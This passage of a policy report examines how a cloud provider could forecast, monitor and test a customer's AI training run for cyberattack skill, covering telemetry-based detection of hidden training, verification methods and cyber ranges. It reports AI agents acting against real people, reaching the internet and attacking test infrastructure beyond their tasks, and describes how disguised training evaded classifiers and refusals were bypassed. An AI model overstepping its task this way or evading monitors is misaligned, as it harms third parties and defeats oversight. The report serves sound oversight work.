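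A reviewer should ask for the results of any trial runs. These results will be better evidence than anything the provider can calculate, and a customer that claims to have none may be inexperienced or unwilling to share them. The provider should forecast a range of skill and expect that models will sometimes exceed it.

### The head start from open-weight models

Most customers with a budget like the one in the example will start from an open-weight model, so it matters how good those models already are. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), its first public estimate of the gap, puts them four to seven months behind the best closed models at cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

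AISI tested two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks that each test a specific skill, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. On The Last Ones, a simulated network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind the best closed models on the short tasks, but on the simulated network it fell short of a seven-month-old closed model that was not at the frontier. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

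A customer can therefore begin with roughly the cyber skill that the best closed models had half a year earlier, without paying for any training. If the 4.7-month doubling time held, a lag of four to seven months would mean the closed models could handle tasks about two to three times as long as open ones could. The reviewer should compare the planned model with the best one anyone can already download. If the planned model is likely to fall below that level, the run adds little to what attackers can already get.

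The estimate is based on open-weight models catching up with closed models from before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which both made unusually large jumps in April 2026. AISI says its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test with the US government's AI standards centre, found that Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model then due for open-weight release, was significantly below the most recent frontier models. Xiaomi's results also show a wide gap in exploit development, the most worrying skill, so the lag there may be longer than seven months. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

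The reviewer should not count a starting model's built-in refusals as a safeguard. AISI notes that anyone with the weights can often easily reverse the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and AISI got past this by asking a few more times.

### Gains after training

Even a perfect forecast of the trained model would miss the capability gains people can get without changing its weights. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call these "non-model gains" and describe three kinds that matter here.

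- **More computing at use.** A model can reason for longer or make many attempts. Goemans and colleagues cite a technique that brought a 4-billion-parameter model level with o3-mini, a larger reasoning model from OpenAI.
- **Better tools and organisation.** Google's Big Sleep gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such system to discover a previously unknown flaw in real software.
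- **Restricted assets.** A government might give a model its private list of undisclosed software flaws, which no outside tester could do.

The CTF-Dojo study measured one such gain. The researchers gave some models written hints from public solutions, with the answers removed. With these hints and no extra training, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 24.3 per cent of the exercises instead of 17.2 per cent. Training improved its score by only a little more, though on a different set of exercises.

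Repeated attempts can be cheap too. AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 for the closed models. A model with a 10 per cent chance of success on each independent attempt has an 88 per cent chance of at least one success in 20 attempts, which would cost about $920 with GLM-5.2. A real defender might notice the first few failures, so repeated attempts work better for developing an exploit in private than for breaking into a guarded network.

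Goemans and colleagues accept that the underlying model still limits what a system can do, even with these gains, and they suggest that elaborate arrangements of tools may help strong models more than weak ones. A plan's list of tools describes only the customer's intended use. Someone who later obtains the weights can add other tools and methods, including ones that nobody had invented when the provider reviewed the plan. A forecast based on the customer's own tools is therefore closer to a minimum than a maximum estimate of the model's cyberattack skill.

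### The plan in the example

The provider should start by asking the company for the exact name and version of the 70-billion-parameter model it plans to use, so that the reviewer can look up published cyber results. A model of that size, trained on 15 trillion tokens, is probably not among the leading open-weight models of 2026. For comparison, Xiaomi's Pro has about a trillion total parameters and was trained on twice as many tokens. The lag of four to seven months that AISI gives applies only to the leading models, so the company's starting point may well be further behind. The reviewer should also ask why the company chose this model over a stronger free one. The reason may be ordinary, such as lower running costs or a team that already knows the model.

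Given the plan and the size of the order, the company is probably planning reinforcement learning. On this cluster, training the model on the CTF-Dojo records would take about half a minute and training it on the Cyber-Zero sessions about 11 minutes, far less than the 30 days ordered. The company's budget of $1.8 million is also between the $0.9 million and $2.6 million that Xiaomi spent on reinforcement learning for its two models. Xiaomi devoted only 4 per cent of the tasks to security, whereas this company could devote all of them.

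The reviewer should next ask what the training will reward. A penetration tester has to show that an attacker could get in, so the company will probably reward working exploits and movement through a network, rather than crashes alone. That makes the run more worrying than one with Xiaomi's mix of tasks at the same cost. The reviewer should also ask how many practice systems the company has, whether stronger models will supply example solutions, and how the starting model performs on the tasks now. If it almost never succeeds, the reinforcement learning may achieve little.

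The company should also name its tests and target scores, with separate scores for finding flaws, triggering known ones, developing exploits and attacking a whole network. Flash's results show that a model can be excellent at triggering known flaws and still poor at developing exploits. If the company hopes only to match the best open-weight models, an attacker would gain little from stealing the new model's weights. If it expects to beat them at developing exploits, the provider has a much stronger reason to insist on testing before the weights leave its cloud.

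On this evidence, the finished model will probably be clearly better than its starting model at tasks like those it practised, but well short of the best closed models. It may not even match Xiaomi's Pro. The provider shouldn't be very confident in that estimate, because no published study covers a month of security practice on a thousand chips. The studies are either on a few hours of imitation or on reinforcement learning in which security was a small part.

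The estimate also depends heavily on the starting model. If the company switched to Pro's weights after signing, it could produce a far more capable model with the same chips in the same 30 days, and its bill from the provider would look the same.

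## Monitoring the run and noticing when it changes

The forecast for the penetration-testing company is valid only if the company trains the model it described, in the way it described. Once the run begins, the provider can partly check this using records its data centre already produces. How much it can check depends first on the kind of service the customer has rented.

### What each type of service reveals

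On a managed training platform, the customer submits a job and the provider's software runs it. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that uses part or all of a physical one. The provider runs a program underneath it, called the hypervisor, which keeps it separate from other customers' machines. With bare metal, the customer gets the whole physical machine and is responsible for all its software. Some of these services offer optional confidential computing, which uses a protected area of the processor, called a trusted execution environment, to hide code and data from the provider even while the job is running.

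| The provider's view of | Managed platform | Virtual machines | Bare metal | Confidential computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips allocated, hours, billing | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| Telemetry (power, memory use and so on) | Full | Usually good | Machine's power draw; chip readings may need software on the customer's system | Power draw; chip readings may be restricted |
| Network traffic | Volume and destination | Volume and destination | Volume and destination | Volume and destination |
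| Storage | Amount, often file names | Amount | Amount on the provider's storage service, little about local disks | Amount |
| Code and training settings | Readable | Readable in principle unless encrypted | Readable only in unencrypted files on the provider's storage | Hidden |
| Data and weights | Readable | Readable in principle unless encrypted | Readable only in unencrypted files on the provider's storage | Hidden |

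Products differ, especially managed platforms, but a provider always has billing and network records. As Heim and colleagues point out, it still controls the network when it hands over a bare-metal machine. An order like the example, for 1,024 chips in about 128 machines, would probably be for bare metal or for virtual machines that each take up a whole physical machine.

### Whether providers can see training at all

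On 29 April 2024, eleven trade associations told the US Commerce Secretary in a letter that the proposed reporting rule was impractical because providers "do not readily have access" to information such as customers' AI training practices (Computer & Communications Industry Association [CCIA], 2024). One of them, the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, went further in its own comments that day, saying that providers have no means of monitoring customers' workloads and so cannot know when a customer is training an AI model.

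The joint letter is right if "training practices" means the code, the data and the training settings, which Heim and colleagues say providers typically cannot keep or inspect, by design. The coalition's broader claim is hard to reconcile with six interviews that the same researchers held with large and small commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024. Many of the providers already collected data on power draw, traffic between machines and how busy the chips were, and used it to understand customers' workloads and improve their services. Google, Microsoft and Alibaba have published research based on such data. The associations' letter also says that many of their members analyse customers' behaviour for signs of risk and try to stop suspicious activity, which would be difficult without any view of what customers do.

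The coalition may have described its own members accurately. Most are small or medium-sized companies, and they include web hosts and domain registries that have no AI clusters. The coalition also doubted that such companies employ people who could interpret a customer's software. That doubt applies less to a provider that rents out a thousand accelerators at a time, because it needs specialists to keep the cluster working.

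### What the provider may inspect and disclose

The contract is usually the first obstacle to reading customer files that a provider can technically access. According to Heim and colleagues, providers access customer data without permission only when this is necessary to keep the cluster healthy or when the law compels them. Telemetry is less sensitive, and providers already collect much of it for maintenance. But using it to judge what a customer is training is a new purpose, and Heim and colleagues want the terms of service to state clearly how the provider will collect, store and use it. They also warn that some telemetry could expose details of the customer's data.

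The US Stored Communications Act limits what providers may give the government, but it doesn't by itself stop a provider from studying its own usage records. The associations' letter describes the Act as prohibiting disclosure of customer records without legal process. That is somewhat too broad, because a provider has more freedom to share billing records and telemetry with another company than with the government. This freedom matters for detecting divided runs. The Act protects the contents of a customer's files more strongly, prohibiting disclosure to anyone, with exceptions that include consent and emergencies involving danger of death or serious injury. A model that might one day help somebody attack a network is unlikely to count as such an emergency.

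European data-protection law applies to information about identifiable people, which includes login records with employees' names and internet addresses but rarely the power draw of a company's cluster. The customer's training data may well contain personal information too. A provider normally handles that data only on the customer's instructions. If it searched the data for its own purposes, it would take on legal responsibility for the search and need its own legal basis. Sending the results to the US government would raise a further problem, because European judges have twice struck down arrangements for transferring personal data to the United States. Both CCIA and Heim and colleagues expect reporting rules to revive that dispute.

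A provider can avoid much of this by monitoring only the hardware and not customers' files. It should still get the customer's written agreement to this monitoring before the run starts, along with permission for any closer inspection it may want later.

### Recognising training from hardware readings

Workload classification means inferring from telemetry or usage records what kind of computing a customer is doing. This works because training a model and running it put different demands on a chip. For the same amount of text, training takes roughly three times as much computing as running the model does, because the software also has to work backwards through the model. Training also tends to repeat the same cycle of steps, and the chips have to exchange results during the process.

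As recently as April 2026, Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested classification against customers who deliberately disguise their jobs. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, have since done so. Their method has four steps:

1. Once a second, software takes nine readings from each chip: how busy the processor is, how busy the memory is, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing in and out over the chip's connection to the rest of the machine. Nvidia's standard tools supply these readings without slowing the job down or exposing code or data.
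2. The software cuts the readings into overlapping windows of 30 seconds.
3. For each window, it calculates 166 summary figures, such as averages, how much each reading varies, and whether the power draw rises and falls in a regular cycle.
4. A random forest labels the window. This is a collection of decision trees, 400 in this case, that each reach a verdict from the summary figures. The trees have learned from earlier windows whose correct labels the researchers knew.

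Patterns over time are essential for telling training apart from other workloads. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 non-training workloads on an H100, nearly all of which involved running a model. In 101 of them, the ratio of calculation to memory traffic fell within the range typical of training, so a simple rule based on that ratio would have raised many false alarms.

The main experiment covered 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop processor to the B200 used in data centres. Of these, 867 were training runs, including 421 in which the researchers tried to hide the training. Another 352 ran finished models, and 185 did something else, such as mining cryptocurrency or rendering video. They kept each run's windows together when splitting the data, so the classifier was never tested on part of a run it had been trained on.

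The classifier labelled 98.2 per cent of windows correctly. It detected 98.9 per cent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the harmless cases. It was also more than 99 per cent accurate on each of the nine chip models when the researchers left that model out of its training data.

Disguised training was harder to detect. Over five rounds, the researchers invented 20 families of disguise and retrained the classifier after each round. It then detected every disguise it had been trained on. It also detected an average of 95.2 per cent of disguises from unfamiliar families, excluding the final round. In that round, the researchers playing the evader knew how the classifier worked, and detection of unfamiliar disguises fell to between 43 and 87 per cent. A provider should therefore keep the details of its classifier secret and expect to update it. The classifier detected at least 99.6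 per cent of disguised training that used several chips at once, and any customer of concern will be using many chips.

### What the error rates mean in a data centre

Even with an error rate of 3 per cent, most of a classifier's flags can be false if training is rare among the windows it checks. Suppose a provider checks 10,000 windows from customers who say they are only running finished models, and 100 of those windows actually come from training. At the published rates, the classifier would catch about 99 of the 100 and wrongly flag about 303 others, so three out of four flags would be false. Heim and colleagues made the same point about earlier classifiers, which were about 95 per cent accurate. They warned that a 5 per cent error rate might be far too high if each false alarm led to a report to a regulator.

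The provider can require more certainty before it flags a window, though it will then miss some training. It can also wait until it has flagged many windows before acting. A day contains 2,880 half-minute windows, and if the errors are random, a harmless job will almost never look like training in most of them. But the errors may be concentrated in particular kinds of harmless job, and a customer running one of those would be flagged all day.

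The experiment can't show which of these is more common, because its runs averaged less than three minutes each. Together they took about 65 hours and used about 117 chip-hours, an amount the cluster in the example would use in seven minutes. Real jobs last for days, pause for repairs and move between phases.

The tests used at most eight chips, all in one machine, whereas the example has 128 such machines connected by a network. Rahman and Tajdari expect training at that scale to remain easy to recognise because the machines have to communicate so much, which is plausible, but they haven't tested it. They also didn't test AMD's chips or Google's and Amazon's own chips. They acknowledge that their collection lacks some jobs that are common in real data centres, such as serving one model to many users at once.

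Their list of training types leaves out reinforcement learning, which is the omission most relevant to the example. While the model generates attempts, the chips do much the same work as when they run a finished model. So a classifier might label large parts of a reinforcement learning run as harmless, or switch back and forth between labels.

All of these results also depend on accurate telemetry, which Rahman and Tajdari assume the customer cannot tamper with. That assumption is reasonable when the provider controls the layer beneath the customer's software, but much less so on bare metal, where the customer's own operating system may supply the readings. A provider can check these readings against measurements the customer doesn't control, such as power at the rack and traffic through the network switches. On one desktop machine, the researchers compared the chip's reported power with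 a meter at the wall and found a correlation of about 0.9 for undisguised jobs.

A provider can easily store the full record in case investigators need it later. Nine readings a second from each of 1,024 chips for 30 days come to about 24 billion numbers. At four bytes each, they would take up less than 100 gigabytes, less than the company's model does.

### Training is visible, its subject is not

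Rahman and Tajdari describe the question that matters for governance as a binary one, whether or not a chip is training a model. That is the right question for a treaty that bans large training runs, but it is much less useful to the provider in the example, whose customer has already said that it will train a model for 30 days. A perfect classifier would confirm that the customer is training a model, but would not show whether the model is learning to attack computers.

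Two customers could fine-tune the same 70-billion-parameter model on the same number of tokens, one with customer-service conversations and the other with records of successful break-ins. Their power use, memory use and network traffic would look almost identical, because the chips would perform the same operations in the same order on different numbers. Reinforcement learning for cyberattacks might leave a few more traces, because the model needs practice systems to attack, which run on CPUs and create traffic within the cluster. But a model learning ordinary programming also needs somewhere to run its code, and the two setups may be hard to tell apart from outside.

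Classification is therefore most useful for checking what a customer has declared. Heim and colleagues suggest asking customers what kind of job they will run on a large cluster, comparing the answer with an automated classification, and following up if the two disagree or the classifier is unsure. Like the comparison with the order at intake, this can expose a lie about the kind of job, but not one about what the model is learning.

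### Proving facts about a run without revealing it

If the provider can't look inside the job, the customer could in principle prove particular facts about it while keeping the code and data secret. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how a chip might sign each of its measurements with a secret digital key. Anyone with the matching public key could then confirm that the measurement came from that chip and that nobody has altered it since. This would make estimates of how much computing a job uses more trustworthy, particularly on bare metal, but it depends on the secure on-chip counters that are still years away.

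A trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor, could let the customer prove more. The customer and the provider would agree on a small checking program, which would run there on the customer's files and release only the answer. The hardware also signs a statement of which program it ran, so the customer can't secretly substitute another. A customer might use this to show that it used a particular dataset, or that it ran a particular test and got a certain score. Nvidia's H100 already supports this for a single chip. O'Gara and colleagues list extending it to many chips and machines as an open problem, partly because different chips in a large run process different portions of the data.

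An inspector could also rerun part of the job from saved checkpoints and a record of the data used between them, as in the stricter form of compute accounting. Scher and Thiergart say this needs a data centre that both sides trust with the customer's secrets, which they call "a tall order" between rival governments. A company and its cloud provider might find this easier because the company already trusts the provider's machines with its model. Purely mathematical proofs that a training run followed its stated steps would not require this trust, but Ansari counts them among the least mature of the 20 mechanisms he reviewed.

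Even a perfect proof can fail to show whether a model will be capable of cyberattacks. A customer could prove that its dataset contained none of a list of known exploits and still produce a model that is good at attacks, because that skill can develop from general programming ability. It could also prove harmless facts about one job while running another on the remaining chips, so the proofs would have to account for nearly all the chip-hours on the bill.

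The starting model is important to know and fairly easy to check now. Anyone can calculate a short digital fingerprint of a published file of weights, and two different files will practically never share one. The company in the example could let the provider run a fingerprint program on its stored copy and compare the result with the public release. Since the weights are public, the check reveals no secrets. However, it shows only that the file is there, and the company might load a different one. Converting the model to another format would also change the fingerprint.

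Scher and Thiergart conclude that most of the verification methods they examined need years of development, but that greater access can often replace technology. A commercial provider could, for example, add a contract clause that lets an independent reviewer examine the training settings and a sample of the tasks under a confidentiality agreement. This is less elegant than a cryptographic proof, but the provider could start including it in contracts within a month.

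### Changes that should reopen the assessment

The provider's first assessment is based on the customer's plan, which can change after the customer signs the contract. The 2024 proposal gives an example of a run that becomes reportable partway through. The table lists the changes most likely to make an earlier assessment wrong.

| Change | Why it matters | Would the provider notice unaided? |
|---|---|---|
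| More chips | The run can be larger, or the customer can train a bigger model | Yes, unless the customer rents them elsewhere |
| A longer run | There is more time for practice and repeated attempts | Yes, because the customer has to extend the rental |
| A switch to reinforcement learning | The model can learn by practising attacks instead of copying examples | Perhaps, but not what earns the reward |
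| A new starting model | Most of the finished model's ability may change at once | Probably not |
| Unexpected outbound traffic | The weights may be leaving, or the model may be reaching outside systems | Yes, though not what encrypted traffic contains |
| A new owner | The people who control the model may have other plans for it | No, except by chance or by checking registries |

The changes that a provider notices most easily are not the most informative. If a customer rents more chips or adds more days, the change will appear in the billing system immediately and somebody in sales will probably have to approve it, so that is a convenient time for a review. But switching to a different starting model, which doesn't show on the bill, may improve a model's skill at attacks more than doubling the rental would.

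A switch to a new starting model may show up in the network records instead. The company's model takes up 140 gigabytes, while a trillion-parameter model such as Xiaomi's Pro would take up about two terabytes in the same number format. If an inbound transfer of that size occurred soon after the start of the run, the provider would have reason to ask about it, though datasets can be just as large. The provider would not notice a newer, more capable model by its transfer size if it were as large as the original.

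The provider may also be able to see a switch to reinforcement learning. Heim and colleagues expect large pre-training runs to keep the chips busy at a fairly constant level, whereas reinforcement learning alternates between generating attempts and updating the weights. If a steady run becomes uneven, the provider can ask why. A fault or a round of testing could also cause the change, and no published study gives an error rate for telling these apart. In the example, the provider already expects reinforcement learning, so the concern is a change in what the model is rewarded for. The company might first reward it for finding flaws and later for moving through a network undetected, and the hardware readings would probably look the same.

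Outbound traffic needs a faster response than the other changes. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, 140 gigabytes of model weights can leave in about two minutes. A provider that reviews its traffic logs each morning would discover the transfer too late to stop it. To prevent the loss, it would have to set a limit in advance on how much data can leave the cluster without approval. Ordinary backups to another site would trigger the same limit, so the customer should list its expected transfers before the run begins. If the concern is a model attacking outside systems, an unfamiliar destination is a more useful warning than the volume of traffic, because an intrusion may need very little data.

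The provider has to rely on the customer to report changes that the provider can't see. The contract should require prompt notice of a new starting model, a change in what the training rewards, a new owner, or test results well above the customer's own forecast. A dishonest customer won't send the notice, but if the provider later discovers the change, it can act on the breach of contract without first showing how dangerous the model is.

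## Testing the model while it trains

Testing the model gives more direct evidence of what it can do than the customer's notices or the provider's records, and testing can start before training ends. A tester can load a saved checkpoint, give it an attack to carry out on a practice target, and record how far it gets.

### What a test involves

The tester first has to choose a checkpoint, and the latest is usually the most informative. A customer that wants a low score could hand over an older one, so the provider can take a digital fingerprint of the tested file and compare it with that of the file the customer later wants to download.

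The tester also has to isolate the model, because a model that is good at attacks may attack the wrong target. AISI gave agents internet access in a cyber test so they would have the same tools as a real attacker. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that some of them then took sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI paused its riskiest tests until it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reviewed how it designs tests. OpenAI also disclosed that models had reached the public internet during exercises that Irregular, a company that tests AI models for developers, had meant to keep offline.

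OpenAI has since given its models very hard exploit tasks in a simulated network and measured how often they attacked the network's own infrastructure instead. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of tests with its safeguards off, and that the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. It is safest to run such tests on a network with no outside connection, with a person who can stop them at any moment. Working offline may lower the model's score somewhat, because it can't download whatever it needs as a real attacker could.

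A language model only produces text, so the tester needs software, called a scaffold, that runs the commands the model writes and returns the results. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a simple scaffold used for AISI's best-known simulated network. The model alternated between reasoning and acting, and it had Kali Linux, a standard collection of hacking tools. The scaffold condensed earlier parts of the record so that the model could keep working on a long attack.

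One attempt says little, because a model may succeed or fail by luck. If it fails in all of n independent attempts, its true chance of success could still be as high as:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. That is 26 per cent after 10 failures and about 10 per cent after 30. An attacker with a 26 per cent chance per attempt would succeed at least once in four attempts about 70 per cent of the time, so ten failures are not very reassuring. The tester also has to set a budget of tokens for each attempt, and models often get further with a larger one.

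Finally, the tester needs a version of the model that doesn't refuse, because refusals can lower its score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 63 per cent on a set of biology laboratory questions, or 90 per cent if every refusal was counted as a correct answer. The second figure is an upper bound, since the model might have got some of the refused questions wrong. For some tests, OpenAI avoids the problem by using a "helpful-only" version of the model. Refusals may be less of an obstacle in the example, because a penetration-testing company needs a model that will carry out attacks.

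### Comparing the kinds of test

| Test | What success shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Question set | The model knows about security | Whether it can use that knowledge |
| Security exercise | It can exploit a weakness that someone planted in a small system | Linking many steps together |
| Benchmark of real software flaws | It can attack software that people actually use | Getting into a victim's network and moving through it |
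| Cyber range | It can carry out a long attack on a simulated network | Usually, anyone defending the network |

Question sets are easy to run but give the weakest evidence. AISI began with chat-based questions in 2023 and moved on to exercises and then to ranges as models improved. Exercises can become too easy within a year or so. No model could complete AISI's expert-level exercises before April 2025, and a year later Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73 per cent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

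Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* shows how much the choice of test affects the result. Irregular gave the same two OpenAI models three sets of tasks:

| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks: attacking a simulated network | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |
| Attacks with several stages | 27% | 59% |
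| Current software and hardware, with no planted flaw | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

On the short network tasks, the models look almost equally capable. On real products, Astra solved two and a half times as many challenges and found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database system and a common browser's JavaScript engine. The browser exploit alone would not have compromised an ordinary user's machine, because Irregular had switched off one of the browser's main protections. Evasion hardly improved. A tester using only one kind of test could have missed either the large gain on real products or the lack of one in evasion.

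Another weakness of tests based on published flaws is that the solutions may be in the model's training data. After Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, that became public between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39 per cent on the new version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on OpenAI's published figures. Memorised solutions may explain part of the drop, but the recent flaws may also be harder, and the two versions may be scored differently. A provider should still insist that tests include some flaws newer than the customer's training data.

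### The AI Security Institute's cyber ranges

Testers most often cite a range called The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. This requires exploring the network, stealing passwords, moving from machine to machine and taking programs apart to see how they work. The steps fall into nine stages, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens.

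| Model | Attempts that finished | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 | not given |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 | about 22 in the first test |

GPT-5.5's earlier result comes from The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. With only ten attempts, small differences are weak evidence. If both Mythos checkpoints had the same 45 per cent chance of finishing, a gap of three or more successes would still appear about a quarter of the time. Cooling Tower, AISI's range for industrial control systems, gives better evidence that the later checkpoint had improved. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that only the later of the two checkpoints finished it.

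By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 could nearly complete The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, so AISI needed a harder test. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports the first results from a new range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The model has to obtain the scrambled form of an administrator's password. AISI spent five months building the range with the security firm SpecterOps and deliberately planted no way in. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

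GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of about $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts that ran to completion, but its median time was 42.6 hours and its median cost was $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, which could nearly finish The Last Ones, failed every time. A single range therefore can't be used to measure both modest and frontier models.

A setup error helped the two successful models. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that they could reach internal servers from the start, although they had no passwords, so AISI plans to test starting positions inside and outside the network separately. One Windows feature that protects passwords was also off. Yet The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling its findings "a floor,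 not a ceiling", because the models did original security research that AISI had not seen before. Both points seem right, since the error made this network easier to break into and the models can probably do things that the test did not require.

Neither The Last Ones nor Zero Energy has anyone defending it. In a real company, security staff might notice odd logins, disconnect a machine or change stolen passwords. On The Last Ones, a model also faces no penalty for triggering an alarm, so it can try noisy methods that would get a human intruder caught. The NCSC's Peter Haigh said the Zero Energy results do not show that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Irregular's flat evasion scores support this caution. But Haigh also said that many real networks may be less secure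 than the simulated one, and a small company may have nobody watching at night.

### Capability levels in developers' frameworks

A test score needs a standard to compare it with, and several AI developers have written one for their own models. OpenAI's framework has two levels for cyberattacks. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, either by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets or by automatically finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. It is Critical if it meets either of these conditions without human help:

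- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems and write working exploits for them. (A hardened system is one whose owner has taken extra steps to protect it.)
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, from start to finish, when someone gives it only a general goal.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a High model needs adequate safeguards before release, while a Critical one also needs them during development.

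In the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model reached the "cyber uplift" level if it could cut the cost of high-impact cyberattacks by a factor of ten or more. In the September 2025 version, the test is whether the model's help would add to expected harm on a severe scale. Anthropic's October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy had no formal cyber threshold, but the company promised to investigate whether its models could greatly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks.

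High fits a provider's needs best, but a provider could not adopt it unchanged. OpenAI wrote it for models that stay on its own servers, where it can add safeguards at release, whereas a cloud customer can download its model and remove any safeguards. Critical is too high to be the only criterion, because OpenAI rates GPT-5.6 Sol only High even though it can nearly complete a 20-hour network attack. Google DeepMind's earlier standard comes closest to what a provider wants to know, which is how much the model would help an attacker, but nobody has agreed on what attacks cost without the model's help.

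All three standards also use words such as "reasonably" and "severe" that a contract would have to replace with test results. A provider could treat a model as High if, for example, it finishes a named range at least once in ten attempts or writes a working exploit for a flaw that became public after its training data was collected. These criteria would go out of date quickly, so the contract should let the provider and customer update them for each new run.

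### How OpenAI reached a decision on Astra

OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6 Astra shows that such a definition can be hard to apply, even for the company that wrote it. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests and advice from experts, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company isolated its test environments, strengthened protection of the weights and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) still called the evidence preliminary.

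OpenAI assigned the Critical level on 1 September. By then it had results from ExploitBench and from the newer set of 20 flaws. While being tested on the newer set, Astra had also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts had also directed the model to attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Its browser attack took effect when the browser opened a web page file, then escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. On the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

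This is strong evidence, but OpenAI still had to use judgement. The definition requires success against "many" hardened systems, while the announcement describes results on one browser and one operating system. Irregular concluded that the abilities it observed were not enough to successfully attack fully hardened targets. Both findings can be true, since the testers used different targets and may have meant different things by "hardened". If a provider had only one of the two reports, its conclusion might have depended on which one.

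OpenAI took 25 days to get from "cannot rule out" to a decision, even with the weights, the training data, its own specialists and outside partners. The run in the example lasts 30 days, so a provider that starts arranging tests only when something looks worrying will probably not have an answer before the rental ends.

### Who could run the tests

| Tester | Access it needs | Main cost | Conflict of interest | Added risk to the weights |
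|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Already has everything | Staff time | Wants a result that lets it keep its model | Very low |
| Provider | Permission to load and question a checkpoint | Hiring security specialists | Earns money from the run, and may sell competing AI services | Low if few staff have access |
| Outside evaluator | Remote use of the model, with refusals off | A fee | Depends on developers for work and access | Low with remote use, higher if it receives a copy |
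| Government institute | The same | Little for the customer, more for the taxpayer | No commercial stake, but possible national-security interests | The same |

The customer knows its model best and can get the strongest performance from it in tests, but has an obvious reason not to. Self-testing can still work. OpenAI published a finding about its own model that delayed the model's release, but it could be held to a public framework, and outside testers might have contradicted it. If the customer is an unknown start-up, the provider should at least require the full logs and have someone else repeat a sample of the tests.

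The provider already has the weights on its machines, so testing there adds little risk of theft. But few providers employ people who can build a cyber range, and a customer may reasonably worry that a provider with its own AI business will learn from the results.

An outside evaluator such as Irregular has the skills and can reuse its tests for many customers. Unlike a company, a government institute can consult security agencies about real attacks. It can also work fast with a cyber range it has already built. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, shortly before OpenAI released it. But AISI's published tests mostly concern leading models, and it might not have time for a start-up's fine-tuned one. A company may also hesitate to show an unreleased attack model to another country's government.

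Whoever runs the test doesn't need a copy of the weights, which can stay where they are. The evaluator needs only a connection to send text to the model and receive commands back, while the practice network runs on separate machines.

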